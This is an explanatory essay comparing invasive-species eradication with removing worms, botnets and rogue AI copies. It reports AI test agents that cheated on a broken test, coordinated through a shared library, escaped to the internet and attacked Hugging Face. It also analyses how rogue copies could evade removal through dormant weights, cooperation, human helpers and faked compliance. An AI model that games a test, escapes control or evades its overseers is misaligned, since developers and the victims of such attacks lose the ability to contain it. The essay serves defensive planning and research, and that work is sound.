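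Waiting makes detection easier because survivors multiply. New Zealand's Department of Conservation normally waits two years after trying to eradicate rats from an island before checking whether it worked. By then, any breeding survivors should have spread across the island. In 1993, managers believed they had cleared Pacific rats from the 90-hectare Coppermine Island. They found rats again two months later, and within nine months of the supposed eradication rats were all over the island. But a long wait also gives survivors or new arrivals time to become established, so the department has checked some high-risk islands every three months instead. Waiting also doesn't reveal organisms that can lie dormant, such as seeds.

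On some islands, managers can hardly check whether any invaders survived. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* describes an attempt on Henderson Island in the South Pacific, where dense vegetation and the cost of keeping a ship and helicopters on site made it impractical to search the whole island. The team dropped poison bait in August 2011. Researchers obtained one rat in May 2012 and 63 in November.

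The standard of proof can change a success rate considerably. In the New Zealand records, 36 per cent of responses with poison succeeded if success requires recovering the rat's body, and 71 per cent if it requires only that nobody found further signs of rats. On two islands where a response counted as successful only because nobody found further signs, rats had established themselves within three years. Russell and colleagues suspect that the original rats had evaded detection, though new ones could also have swum over.

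The Lazarus effect is the reappearance of a population that people thought was gone. In California, where agencies have fought the Mediterranean fruit fly since 1975, researchers have disputed whether new outbreaks come from fresh arrivals or from flies that earlier programmes missed. Border inspections would help only against fresh arrivals.

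## Finding and removing worms, botnets and rogue AI copies

Malicious software that copies itself is a closer precedent for a rogue AI population than rats or weeds. A computer virus attaches to a program or disk and spreads when people share it, while a worm spreads across a network without their help. A botnet is a group of infected machines that its operators control. Most viruses never spread widely, but once a worm or botnet has infected hundreds of thousands of machines, defenders have rarely managed to remove all of it.

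### How many computer viruses spread

In the early 1990s, IBM researchers Kephart and White compared the viruses in their laboratory's collection with those that infected a large, stable group of office PCs. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* reports that only 15 to 20 per cent of the known viruses had ever caused a real incident, and that they had seen most of those only once or twice. In 1991 the ten most common viruses caused 69 per cent of the incidents. Another 73 viruses caused the rest, and half of those appeared only once.

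By 1995 the share had fallen below 10 per cent, as White, Kephart and Chess reported in *Computer Viruses* (1995), a study of several hundred thousand PCs. This share measures something different from the tens rule, despite the similar figure. It may be too low as a success rate, because some viruses in the collection may never have left the computers they were written on. But it also counts as successes a virus that infected one office and then vanished, and one that somebody released fifty times before it spread.

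The researchers explain the low share with an epidemic threshold. In their models, which resemble the birth-death model, a virus can spread widely only if it infects new machines faster than people find and clean infected ones, meaning R is above 1. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) says most viruses are rare partly because they fall below this threshold. White and colleagues add that a virus above it may still die out before it spreads much, as a lone founder often does.

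The firms that IBM monitored were below the threshold themselves. When they were first introducing anti-virus software, training and central reporting, the average incident involved 3.4 PCs. In 1991, with those measures in place, it involved 1.6. If R is below 1 and an outbreak starts on one machine, the average number of machines infected in total is:

size of outbreak = 1/(1 − R)

By this formula, R inside the firms fell from about 0.7 to about 0.4. The true values were probably a little higher, because an incident counted as size zero if staff caught the infected diskette before it reached any PC. Several of the same viruses were holding steady or increasing in the rest of the world, and they kept entering the firms from there. Rogue AI copies could likewise die out where people monitor for them and still persist elsewhere.

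Anti-virus software worked well within an organisation, but White and colleagues conclude that changes in computers, not this software, caused the major shifts in which viruses were common worldwide. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread when people started their machines from diskettes, and it became rare after people switched to starting them from hard disks.

In 1992 news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe the disks of hundreds of thousands of PCs, or even millions, on 6 March. The same IBM researchers had found that the virus was not very common, and they expected it to destroy the data on only about as many PCs as random disk failures would that day. The predicted disaster did not happen. However, viruses like Michelangelo mostly travelled on diskettes and took months or years to become widespread, whereas worms and botnets that use the internet have spread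 much faster.

### Four botnets

Conficker, Mirai, Emotet and Kimwolf all infected at least half a million machines, and defenders fought each of them in a different way.

| Botnet | Largest reported size | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | Over 10 million Windows computers | An industry coalition, within three months | Nearly a million machines after six years and up to 500,000 after ten |
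| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices | Guilty pleas by its authors, after 16 months | Many variants that other people built from its code |
| Emotet (2014) | Over 1.6 million computers in ten months | An international police takedown, after more than six years | Nothing for ten months, then a new botnet |
| Kimwolf (2025) | Over 2 million devices, mostly Android TV boxes | Network operators blocked its servers, within months | Too recent to say |

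The sizes are rough, and the one for Emotet includes computers that people had cleaned in the meantime.

The Conficker worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared. It spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Each infected machine looked for instructions at a list of web domains that changed daily. According to the Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010), early versions generated 250 domains a day. Microsoft, anti-virus companies, academics and the organisations that run the domain name system formed the group to block these domains.

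The defenders had to block every domain because the worm's creators needed only one. If each of a day's 250 domains had a 99 per cent chance of being blocked, all of them would be blocked on only 8 per cent of days. A later version drew on 50,000 domains a day. ICANN (2010), which coordinates the domain name system, describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

The Conficker Working Group's effort largely worked, in that the worm's creators never gained control of the botnet. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group considered this its biggest success and not being able to clean the infected machines its biggest failure. The group also failed to identify the creators. Conficker was never used for anything worse than selling fake security software, which brought in little money, according to Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why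 the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years after defenders took over the domains, even though its creators had abandoned it. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Infected machines were disappearing more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP computers.

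These figures suggest that the number of infected machines halved about every 22 months until 2015, but only once in the next four years. The estimates come from different sources, so the slowdown may not be real. A slowdown would make sense, though, because the machines still infected after six years are the ones that nobody maintains, so removal efforts tend to miss them.

The Mirai malware got into devices by trying factory-set passwords. It was stored only in working memory, so restarting a device removed it, but a device whose password had not changed could be infected again within minutes. Its creators published the code in September 2016, about two months after Mirai appeared. By the time they pleaded guilty in December 2017, other people were running their own versions, which the arrests did not stop. Police would face the same problem with an open-weight AI model, since arresting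 some of the people running it would not stop the others.

The operation against the Emotet botnet came closest to eradication. In January 2021 police from eight countries took control of its command servers, which sent instructions to infected machines. They used the servers to distribute an update that uninstalled Emotet in April. But people who had the code were still free, and in November they began using TrickBot, another botnet, to install Emotet on computers TrickBot already controlled. Within four months it was on about 130,000 machines. A biologist would call this a reinvasion, because the new population did not descend from survivors of the old one.

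The Kimwolf botnet spread mainly through cheap TV boxes with poor security, whose owners had little reason to suspect an infection. Network operators blocked hundreds of its command servers, but the people running the botnet kept replacing them. They also began storing the servers' addresses on a public blockchain, where nobody can delete them.

Zhou and Freeman needed 15 boxes of this kind, with 4 gigabytes of memory each, to run a 26-billion-parameter model. If all two million Kimwolf devices had that much memory, they could run about 130,000 copies, each generating less than half a token a second. Many such boxes have less memory, so the real number would be lower. Still, Kimwolf's operators captured the two million devices within months, so a shortage of poorly protected machines is unlikely to stop an AI that can run on them.

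### Why infections outlast the response

Conficker shrank for a decade because it lost infected machines faster than it gained new ones, so it doesn't count as a persistent population for those years. Emotet and Mirai lasted because people kept rebuilding them. So none of these cases shows that a population of programs can sustain itself after its makers have gone.

Mozi is a botnet of small internet-connected devices that pass instructions directly to one another, without a command server. In late 2023, somebody sent out an update designed to shut it down, and many observers considered it dead. More than two years later, infected devices were still communicating, looking for new devices to infect and passing on the program, although nobody was maintaining it. New infections may be replacing the devices it loses, but a slow decline would look similar for years.

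Unpatched machines helped all of these botnets, and the effect of securing them is easy to calculate. Suppose that copies find their hosts at random and that owners secure a share v of the suitable machines. R falls to R × (1 − v), so the population can no longer sustain itself once:

v > 1 − 1/R

Defenders can stop a population of copies from growing without finding any of them, if they secure enough machines. They need to secure 17 per cent of machines if R is 1.2, half if R is 2, and 80 per cent if R is 5. Epidemiologists calculate how many people to vaccinate in the same way. However, unsecured machines are not spread evenly. If 80 per cent of companies patch everything and the others patch nothing, copies could persist at the companies that don't patch.

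Taking away a botnet's command servers prevents its operators from using it, and for Conficker that removed most of the danger. A rogue AI copy that runs its own weights needs no instructions from outside, so it has no command server to take away. Defenders also could not order every copy to uninstall itself, as the police did with Emotet. A lineage that rents its intelligence from an AI provider does have such a weak point, because it depends on that provider.

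### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident in which AI agents escaped a company's control happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It ran thousands of agents in separate, closed environments. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

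The agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software library. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used this "message board" between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

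OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. According to its technical report, in May agents had used the library to exchange messages and reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents misusing the library, but the staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the library, OpenAI took it offline, cancelled their credentials and closed the flaws it knew of. It restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later agents were exchanging messages again, and on 9 July one used a different flaw to get back onto the internet.

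The clean-up removed the population of agents but left its source in place, because OpenAI itself launched the new agents. Some of them ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier message board was active. The new agents did not need to inherit anything from the ones OpenAI had removed.

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network by agents in another test alerted the company on 19 July. Investigators connected the two cases on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken the same credentials.

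By then the attack had been over for a week. METR found that activity dropped sharply after many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, but it doesn't know why so many stopped at once. So defenders can't take much credit for ending the attack, although Hugging Face had replaced some of the stolen credentials.

No copy is known to have persisted outside OpenAI. The agents ran programs on Hugging Face's machines and took credentials, data and code, but the models directing them stayed on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI's account of the attack records no transfer of weights. The incident was therefore a breakout followed by an attack, without self-exfiltration. It provides little evidence about how long a rogue copy would last, but more about how quickly a capable company notices a problem.

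During the clean-up, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the library, and used them to regain administrator access. Such leftovers can restart an invasion. OpenAI locked down the research model's weights by 23 July but missed another version from the same family, which kept running on the company's own computers until OpenAI found it and shut it down on 29 July.

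METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's response, so the account of both comes from OpenAI.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

Two months before the attack, METR published its assessment of whether agents used inside AI companies could go rogue. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its finding that agents at the four participating companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. METR thought the agents probably could not keep one going if the company investigated.

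80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an assessment for which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil version of its Claude model and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment without being caught. The assessment covers only mid-February to mid-March 2026, and companies have since built more capable models.

The July incident fits both halves of METR's finding fairly well. Hundreds of agents worked for days on a project that nobody had approved, and OpenAI began shutting them out about a day after it understood what was happening. But the reassuring half depends on somebody investigating, and OpenAI's staff had looked into the agents' activity in June and let it continue.

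An investigation is also much easier inside a company, because the company owns the machines and can read the agents' transcripts. The company has neither advantage once a copy reaches somebody else's computer.

### Who can act on an outside copy

The developer can act fastest, but only against agents that depend on its own servers. If an agent gets its answers from the developer's model through an account, the developer can close that account within minutes of identifying it. If the copy runs stolen weights on another company's machines, the developer can do little except tell that company.

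A cloud firm can switch off any machine it rents out, so it could remove a rogue AI copy within minutes once it knew which customer was the copy. But it never inspects the software that most of its customers run, and it may hesitate to cut off a paying customer on another company's word. Nobody has publicly reported a case involving a rogue AI, so we don't know how long that decision would take.

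The owner of a hacked machine can wipe it, and a company with a security team might do so on the day it learns of the problem. Other owners may get little help. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers did not bother to help customers infected with the Conficker worm because they thought it was no longer dangerous. Providers might treat an AI copy the same way if it caused no obvious harm.

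Network operators can isolate a copy within hours by blocking traffic to and from its address. This stops an agent that relies on a rented model over the network from working. A copy with its own weights keeps running and can resume its activity online when it finds another connection.

Police can seize servers and arrest people, and courts can sometimes authorise them to remove software from victims' machines. Police are thorough but slow, and German investigators worked on Emotet for about two and a half years before the takedown. If a rogue copy has no human operator, police have nobody to arrest, but there is also nobody to rebuild the population from outside unless the weights are public.

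In most cases several of these parties have to cooperate, and they can move only as fast as the slowest one. The Conficker coalition took almost three months to form, despite the worm's size. Once OpenAI had found the evidence, it and Hugging Face needed only a day to establish that they were investigating the same attack.

### What a month's delay costs

The table applies the earlier Toronto worm calculation to three growth rates. It gives the number of copies defenders would face when they notice a population that began with one.

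| Days before discovery | Doubling every day | Doubling every three days | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| 30 | Limited by suitable hosts | About 1,000 | 20 |
| 60 | Limited by suitable hosts | About 1 million | 380 |

OpenAI took eleven days from the first message on the July board to the alert, close to the ten-day median for detecting company intrusions. A copy on a home device could easily go unnoticed for a month. If the number of copies doubled every three days, there would be about 1,000 by then.

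If the copies doubled daily, the formula would give about a billion after 30 days, far more than the number of machines that could run a capable model. Growth would stop when the hosts ran out, after about 13 days with 10,000 suitable hosts or about 20 days with a million. The population would therefore be the same size whether it was found after 30 days or 60, but reducing the number of vulnerable hosts beforehand would make it smaller.

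Speed also matters after discovery because surviving copies, like surviving rats, multiply between rounds of removal. If each round removes a share q, rounds are t days apart and the population doubles every T days, it shrinks only if:

(1 − q) × 2^(t/T) < 1

Suppose each round of removal eliminates 90 per cent of the copies. If the remaining copies double every three days, the rounds have to be less than ten days apart to shrink the population. If they double daily, the limit is about three days and eight hours. The population would grow in both cases if a coalition needed two weeks to agree on each round.

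Slowing the copies' reproduction, for example by patching the flaw they use to spread, can therefore help as much as finding more of them. If the copies doubled every three days, weekly rounds of removal would take about ten weeks to reduce 1,000 copies to one, but only three weeks if the copies could not reproduce.

These calculations assume that defenders know what to look for. The first copy they find would probably be the most useful, because they could learn from it which model the copies run, how they get in and what traffic they produce. In the July case, investigators got a similar advantage from the agents' stored files.

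### Last resorts

If rogue copies spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe, governments might consider measures that affect every computer at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for RAND, an American research organisation. He considered only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice, not local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

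The first option is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Each explosion delivers a strong pulse to only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 weapons. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and data centres may be similarly well shielded. The pulse would probably do more harm to power grids, which people also depend on. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

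The second is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers attacking the systems that route traffic and translate domain names, and physically disconnecting the exchange points and undersea cables. The internet has too many redundant connections for a complete physical shutdown, with more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables in use or planned. Disabling the domain name system might be more feasible, since organisations based in the United States run most of its central servers. But computers keep local records of addresses, so most lookups would take about a day to fail, and a capable AI could manage without domain names.

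A successful internet shutdown would contain the copies but leave them all running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet to coordinate. This partly supports the Paris essay's claim that switching off the internet would not solve the problem. But a shutdown would stop the copies from reproducing, which is what makes repeated searches succeed.

The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue copies need. Another, hunter/killer AI, would track the copies down and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they don't exist yet. A hunter would have to be independent enough to defeat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and he suspects it can't be both. The hunter's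 main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue copies would have to scavenge for computing power.

Somebody tried something similar against an ordinary worm in 2003 by releasing Welchia, a worm that removed Blaster from infected computers and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks. A self-spreading program that hunts rogue AI copies could also establish itself where nobody wants it.

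Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), likewise recommends better protection for model weights.

His conclusion is about an AI that threatens the survival of governments or humanity. A few dozen copies that commit fraud to rent computing power would never justify such measures, so the failure of those measures doesn't show whether ordinary methods could remove a small population. But if a population outgrew ordinary methods, there might be no effective way to remove it.

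### Working out who is responsible

All of these responses assume that the authorities know they are dealing with a rogue AI. RAND tested this assumption in an exercise it ran four times in 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

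The players wanted very different responses depending on the culprit. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, but some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences for critical infrastructure.

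Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be almost impossible. The scenario had told them that the agents had already spread around the world, so their view isn't independent evidence. Their practical complaints are more informative. They said the government had no detailed plan for such an attack, lacked people who could analyse an AI model quickly, and would depend on private companies for information about what was happening on their networks.

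In a real incident, a rogue population could keep growing during the week that passes between the two parts of the exercise. It would grow fivefold if it doubled every three days and 128-fold if it doubled daily. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were involved, even though OpenAI had the agents' records on its own servers. The Conficker Working Group, which had no such records, never found out who wrote the worm.

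## Where escaped software differs from an introduced species

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks compared dangerous AI agents to an invasive species in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. It presents them as an illustration of the method and discusses the method's limitations.

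Comparisons with introduced species are reliable only to the extent that software resembles organisms. Some differences make a rogue population more likely to persist than we would expect from biology, and others make it less likely. The differences also matter at different times, so one that protects a large population may not help a lone founder.

| Difference from a species | What it changes | Odds of persistence | When it matters most |
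|---|---|---|---|
| Copies can choose hosts, plan and learn | Reproduction | Higher | From the first copy |
| Copies can pool their work | Reproduction | Higher | Once there are several |
| Copies have no evolved drive to reproduce | Reproduction | Lower | From the first copy |
| Identical copies share weaknesses | Removal | Lower | Once there are many |
| Stored weights can outlast a purge | Removal | Higher | After a purge |
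| People can shelter or release copies | Removal and introductions | Higher | At any time |
| Anyone can download published weights | Introductions | Higher | After eradication |
| Every host machine has an owner | Removal | Lower | From the first copy |
| Defenders can adapt and use AI | Removal | Lower | After discovery |

### Copies that choose, learn and cooperate

A mussel larva has to settle near where the ship discharges it, but an agent can check whether a machine can run the model before trying to copy itself there. If two-thirds of an agent's attempts would otherwise go to machines that could never host it, learning to skip them triples R. An agent can also read an error message and try something else, which helps most in the first days, when losing a few copies could end the lineage.

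A copy's descendants can inherit what it learns, as they did through the notes in Anthropic's test. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts this with biological evolution, which has to wait for useful random mutations. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* adds that if one AI learned to escape human control, every other AI could immediately learn how. That is true only of copies that can communicate, and communication can expose them. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face left many messages for investigators to read.

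Cooperation may also create a population threshold. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population that loses a share μ of its members in each round and adds κ new ones per member whenever an attempt to gain resources succeeds. They count only active systems that can help add others, so weights on a disk don't count. An agent that was already running counts if the population recruits it, as happened in the Hugging Face attack, whereas an introduced species can't turn native organisms into members of its own species.

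If the copies work separately and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the population grows when κq is greater than μ, whatever its size. In the terms used so far, R is κq/μ. If all N copies work on one attempt together, their chance of success rises with their number:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × N^(−β)

Here p₁ is a lone copy's chance of success and β measures how much extra copies help. The population now grows only if it is larger than a critical size:

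critical size = ((1 − p₁)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

Crawley and Tanaka illustrate this with a β of 0.035, at which doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only 2.4 per cent, and a break-even success rate, μ/κ, of 20 per cent. The critical size is about 136 copies if a lone copy succeeds 5 per cent of the time, about 29 if it succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and about six if it succeeds 15 per cent of the time. A copy that succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time exceeds the break-even rate without any others.

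This would be a strong Allee effect, so a lone founder would usually fail where hundreds of agents escaping together might succeed, and safety tests on small groups could miss the danger. But nobody has measured such a threshold. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published data on agents doing cybersecurity tasks together cover groups of at most 16, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. They also leave shortages of computing power out of their model and assume that large groups lose the same share of members as small ones, even though large groups may be easier to detect.

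### One weakness in every copy

All copies of a model have the same weights, and often the same harness and prompt. If defenders learn to recognise one copy, or find a flaw that makes it crash, the same method will probably work on the others.

The birth-death formula treats the founders' fates as independent, so it doesn't account for threats that kill all the copies together. For example, a new security measure might kill any given copy with probability 0.3. If it works on each of a hundred copies independently, the chance that it kills them all is 0.3¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁵². If it works on all of them or none, the chance is 30 per cent. The population's chance of survival is then at most 70 per cent, and starting with a million copies wouldn't raise that limit.

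If a shock that kills every copy has probability h, and the survivors otherwise follow the birth-death model, then for R above 1:

chance of establishment = (1 − h) × (1 − (d/b)ⁿ)

The table uses an R of 1.2.

| Founders | No shared shock | 30% chance of a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 12% |
| 10 | 84% | 59% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 70% |

Shared weaknesses also set a minimum risk of extinction for an established population, however large it is. If shocks that kill every copy come once every two years on average, the population has at most a 61 per cent chance of lasting a year.

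A shock can end a population without killing every copy at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose members fail together because they share weights and infrastructure. Lo and Zhao assess each lineage by the average logarithm of its growth, which shows how a typical lineage fares when good and bad periods compound.

Imagine a population that grows 30 per cent in a normal month, but loses 95 per cent of its copies in one month out of ten. The average size across many such populations rises by 17.5 per cent a month. But a typical one changes each month by a factor of:

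1.3^0.9 × 0.05^0.1 ≈ 0.94

The population shrinks by about 6 per cent a month because its losses strike many copies at once. If the same losses struck copies independently, a large population would grow by about 17.5 per cent a month. R can therefore average above 1 in a population that is heading for extinction.

How much this helps defenders depends on whether one measure can reach every copy. The machines infected by the Conficker worm shared a flaw that an available patch fixed, but they had different owners, many of whom never installed it. If a rented-intelligence lineage depends on one AI provider, a measure taken by that provider could come much closer to reaching every copy.

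### Dormant weights

Model weights on a disk use no electricity, earn nothing and attract little attention. They resemble the seeds that make weeds hard to eradicate, except that seeds eventually die, while a file can last as long as somebody keeps the disk or copies the file to a new one. A file also can't start by itself, as a seed does when conditions are right. A program or a person has to run it, and by then its passwords may have expired and the software it depends on may no longer work.

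Whether a population had been eradicated depends on how a stored copy restarts. The population was still there if its copies had arranged for a program to restart one later, but a stranger finding the file and running it is a new introduction. Defenders who see no activity for six months can't tell in advance which of these will happen, if either. If 100 forgotten files each have a 1 per cent chance of restarting in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will restart that year.

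Dormant copies don't reproduce, so they slow a population's growth, but they can protect it against shared shocks. In the earlier example, suppose that keeping some copies in storage lowers growth in a normal month from 30 to 25 per cent, but leaves 20 per cent of the population alive after a shock instead of 5 per cent. A typical population then grows by about 4 per cent a month instead of shrinking by 6 per cent. Dormancy is little help to a lone founder, because a single copy can't be dormant and reproduce at the same time.

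### Helpers and new releases

People might hide an escaped AI copy from those trying to remove it, because it makes them money, they feel sorry for it or they want to cause harm. People also spread many species by accident and some on purpose, but few would protect rats from trappers. A helper who pays to rent the copy's machine and repairs it lowers the removal rate, while one who starts a new copy after each purge increases the number of introductions.

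Lo and Zhao's model suggests that natural selection favours some helpful behaviour, even though it uses up resources, if a lineage can't restore itself after a shock and people restore only the copies that have been useful to them. If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful copies can't exceed the chance of a shock in each generation divided by the fraction of a copy's resources that helping uses. With shocks in 2 per cent of generations and helping using 20 per cent of a copy's resources, at most a tenth of the copies would be helpful. The advantage disappears if people can't tell which copies helped them, or if the lineage becomes good enough at restoring itself.

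Published weights make new introductions possible at any time, even after every rogue copy is gone. If people release 20 agents a year, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of founding a lasting population, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will do so within a year of eradication. Later agents may also run on better models, whereas rats that return to a cleared island are much like the ones removed.

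*The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that open-weight models will become a threat of this kind once they are cheap enough to run, and that self-replicating weights will appear by the end of 2027. It describes self-exfiltration by a frontier model as impractical for now because the copy would need something like a million-dollar GPU cluster. The date is a personal guess, but the reasoning about hardware fits the rental prices. Each new introduction of a secret model requires another theft or escape, so it could stay eradicated much longer than an open-weight model.

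### A habitat with owners

Invasive species can live in forests and seas that nobody watches, whereas an AI copy runs on a machine that somebody owns, powers and can switch off. Cloud firms also meter what their customers use. Both facts should make the removal rate higher for AI copies than for most animals, at least where the owner monitors the machine.

A few neglected machines can cancel much of that advantage. Suppose nine out of ten copies land on machines whose owners remove them after five days, and the tenth lasts 200 days on a neglected machine. The average copy lasts 24.5 days. If the attentive owners cut their response time from five days to one, the average would fall only to 20.9 days, reducing R by 15 per cent. Halving the time on the neglected machines would cut R by about 41 per cent. Defenders would therefore gain more from reaching the owners of neglected machines than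 from speeding up owners who already respond within days.

METR found in its assessment of AI companies that a determined owner is a serious obstacle even for a capable agent. But METR also warned that this could change quickly, according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*.

Defenders can adapt faster against software than against animals, because they can distribute a new detection method to millions of machines without visiting any of them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue to escaped AI. He points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a new virus may have a temporary advantage, but defenders usually update their protection long before it has infected every computer. He expects cybersecurity experts to use obedient AI systems to track down rogue ones, a milder version of the hunter/killer AI that Vermeer considered. The same advances in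 AI could also help rogue copies find new flaws, so it isn't clear which side would gain more.

### Does imperfect control breed escape?

If copies vary, removing those that are easiest to catch leaves the others to reproduce. This is a central worry in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. In experiments with simple digital organisms, uncontrolled replication has repeatedly produced cheating, parasitism and deception. One such system, Tierra, let small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations.

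Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control on the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that help the systems escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They want reproduction to remain under centralised human control that is, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". Such control is no longer possible for models whose weights are already public.

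Selection requires copies that differ in ways their descendants inherit. Suppose ten of 1,000 copies have a trait that helps them survive a purge. If the purge kills 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of those with the trait, about ten ordinary copies and five with the trait remain, so the trait's share rises from 1 per cent to about a third. A second purge before they reproduce would leave fewer than three copies on average, almost all of them with the trait. These may rebuild the population if defenders then stop for a month, but continued purges may well remove them.

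Imperfect control can therefore still succeed. Resistance is most likely when a large population faces the same treatment for a long time, as the mice on Lord Howe Island did. If one copy in 100 carries a trait, a group of ten copies has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it.

Selection can't act on a population of identical copies, and a single measure may remove them all. Variation would make the copies harder to remove that way, but it takes time or effort to produce. An AI lineage might shorten that time by redesigning itself deliberately. *The Next Ecology* suggests that a copy could experiment on its descendants to see which do best. Retraining a large model needs far more computing power than running it, while changing a prompt needs little, so a small rogue population would probably start with the prompt.

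Controls can also backfire before any escape. Lo and Zhao consider four types of AI system: one that puts its own replication first, one that complies with human wishes, one that only appears to comply, and one that replicates outside human control. Evaluators misjudge one in ten systems of the first two types, and people cut the replication of any system they judge to be self-directed. In their example, real compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking compliance by 15 per cent, and escaping by 20 per cent.

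Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-directed systems, and a stronger one slows compliant systems so much when evaluators misjudge them that systems faking compliance grow faster. If the loss from escaping were 14 per cent instead of 20, escaping systems would grow fastest under a 90 per cent penalty, which would raise the number of introductions. The losses are invented for the example, and developers can retrain a system as well as restrict it, so the model doesn't show that current penalties are too strong. It does give a reason to improve evaluations before making penalties harsher.

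### Domesticated software

Boudry's main objection to evolutionary warnings is that AI systems are domesticated. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. Developers, customers and regulators mostly prefer obedient, cooperative systems, so competition between companies need not produce selfish ones. Boudry also contrasts AI with the virus behind COVID-19, whose ancestors had spread in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years. No AI system descends from ancestors that survived attempts to remove them.

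An escaped language model is at a disadvantage as a founder because it does nothing until somebody or something prompts it, whereas every animal that arrives in a new place comes from an unbroken line of animals that reproduced. The Qwen copies that refused to continue at the third hop would have left no descendants. Refusals like these also make the number of offspring vary more from copy to copy, which lowers a lone founder's odds of establishing a population.

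Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Breeding cattle for traits such as milk yield didn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can run commands and use passwords. OpenAI's agents had no evolved drive to escape, but they still broke out of a test to get a better score.

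The two sides also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues think that when many people copy and modify a model, the result resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also shaped medieval crops and dogs, often unconsciously, and he counts a criminal who develops a harmful agent as another breeder. He may be right about evolutionary theory, but this should not reassure defenders much, because a criminal can select for the traits that make an agent hard to remove.

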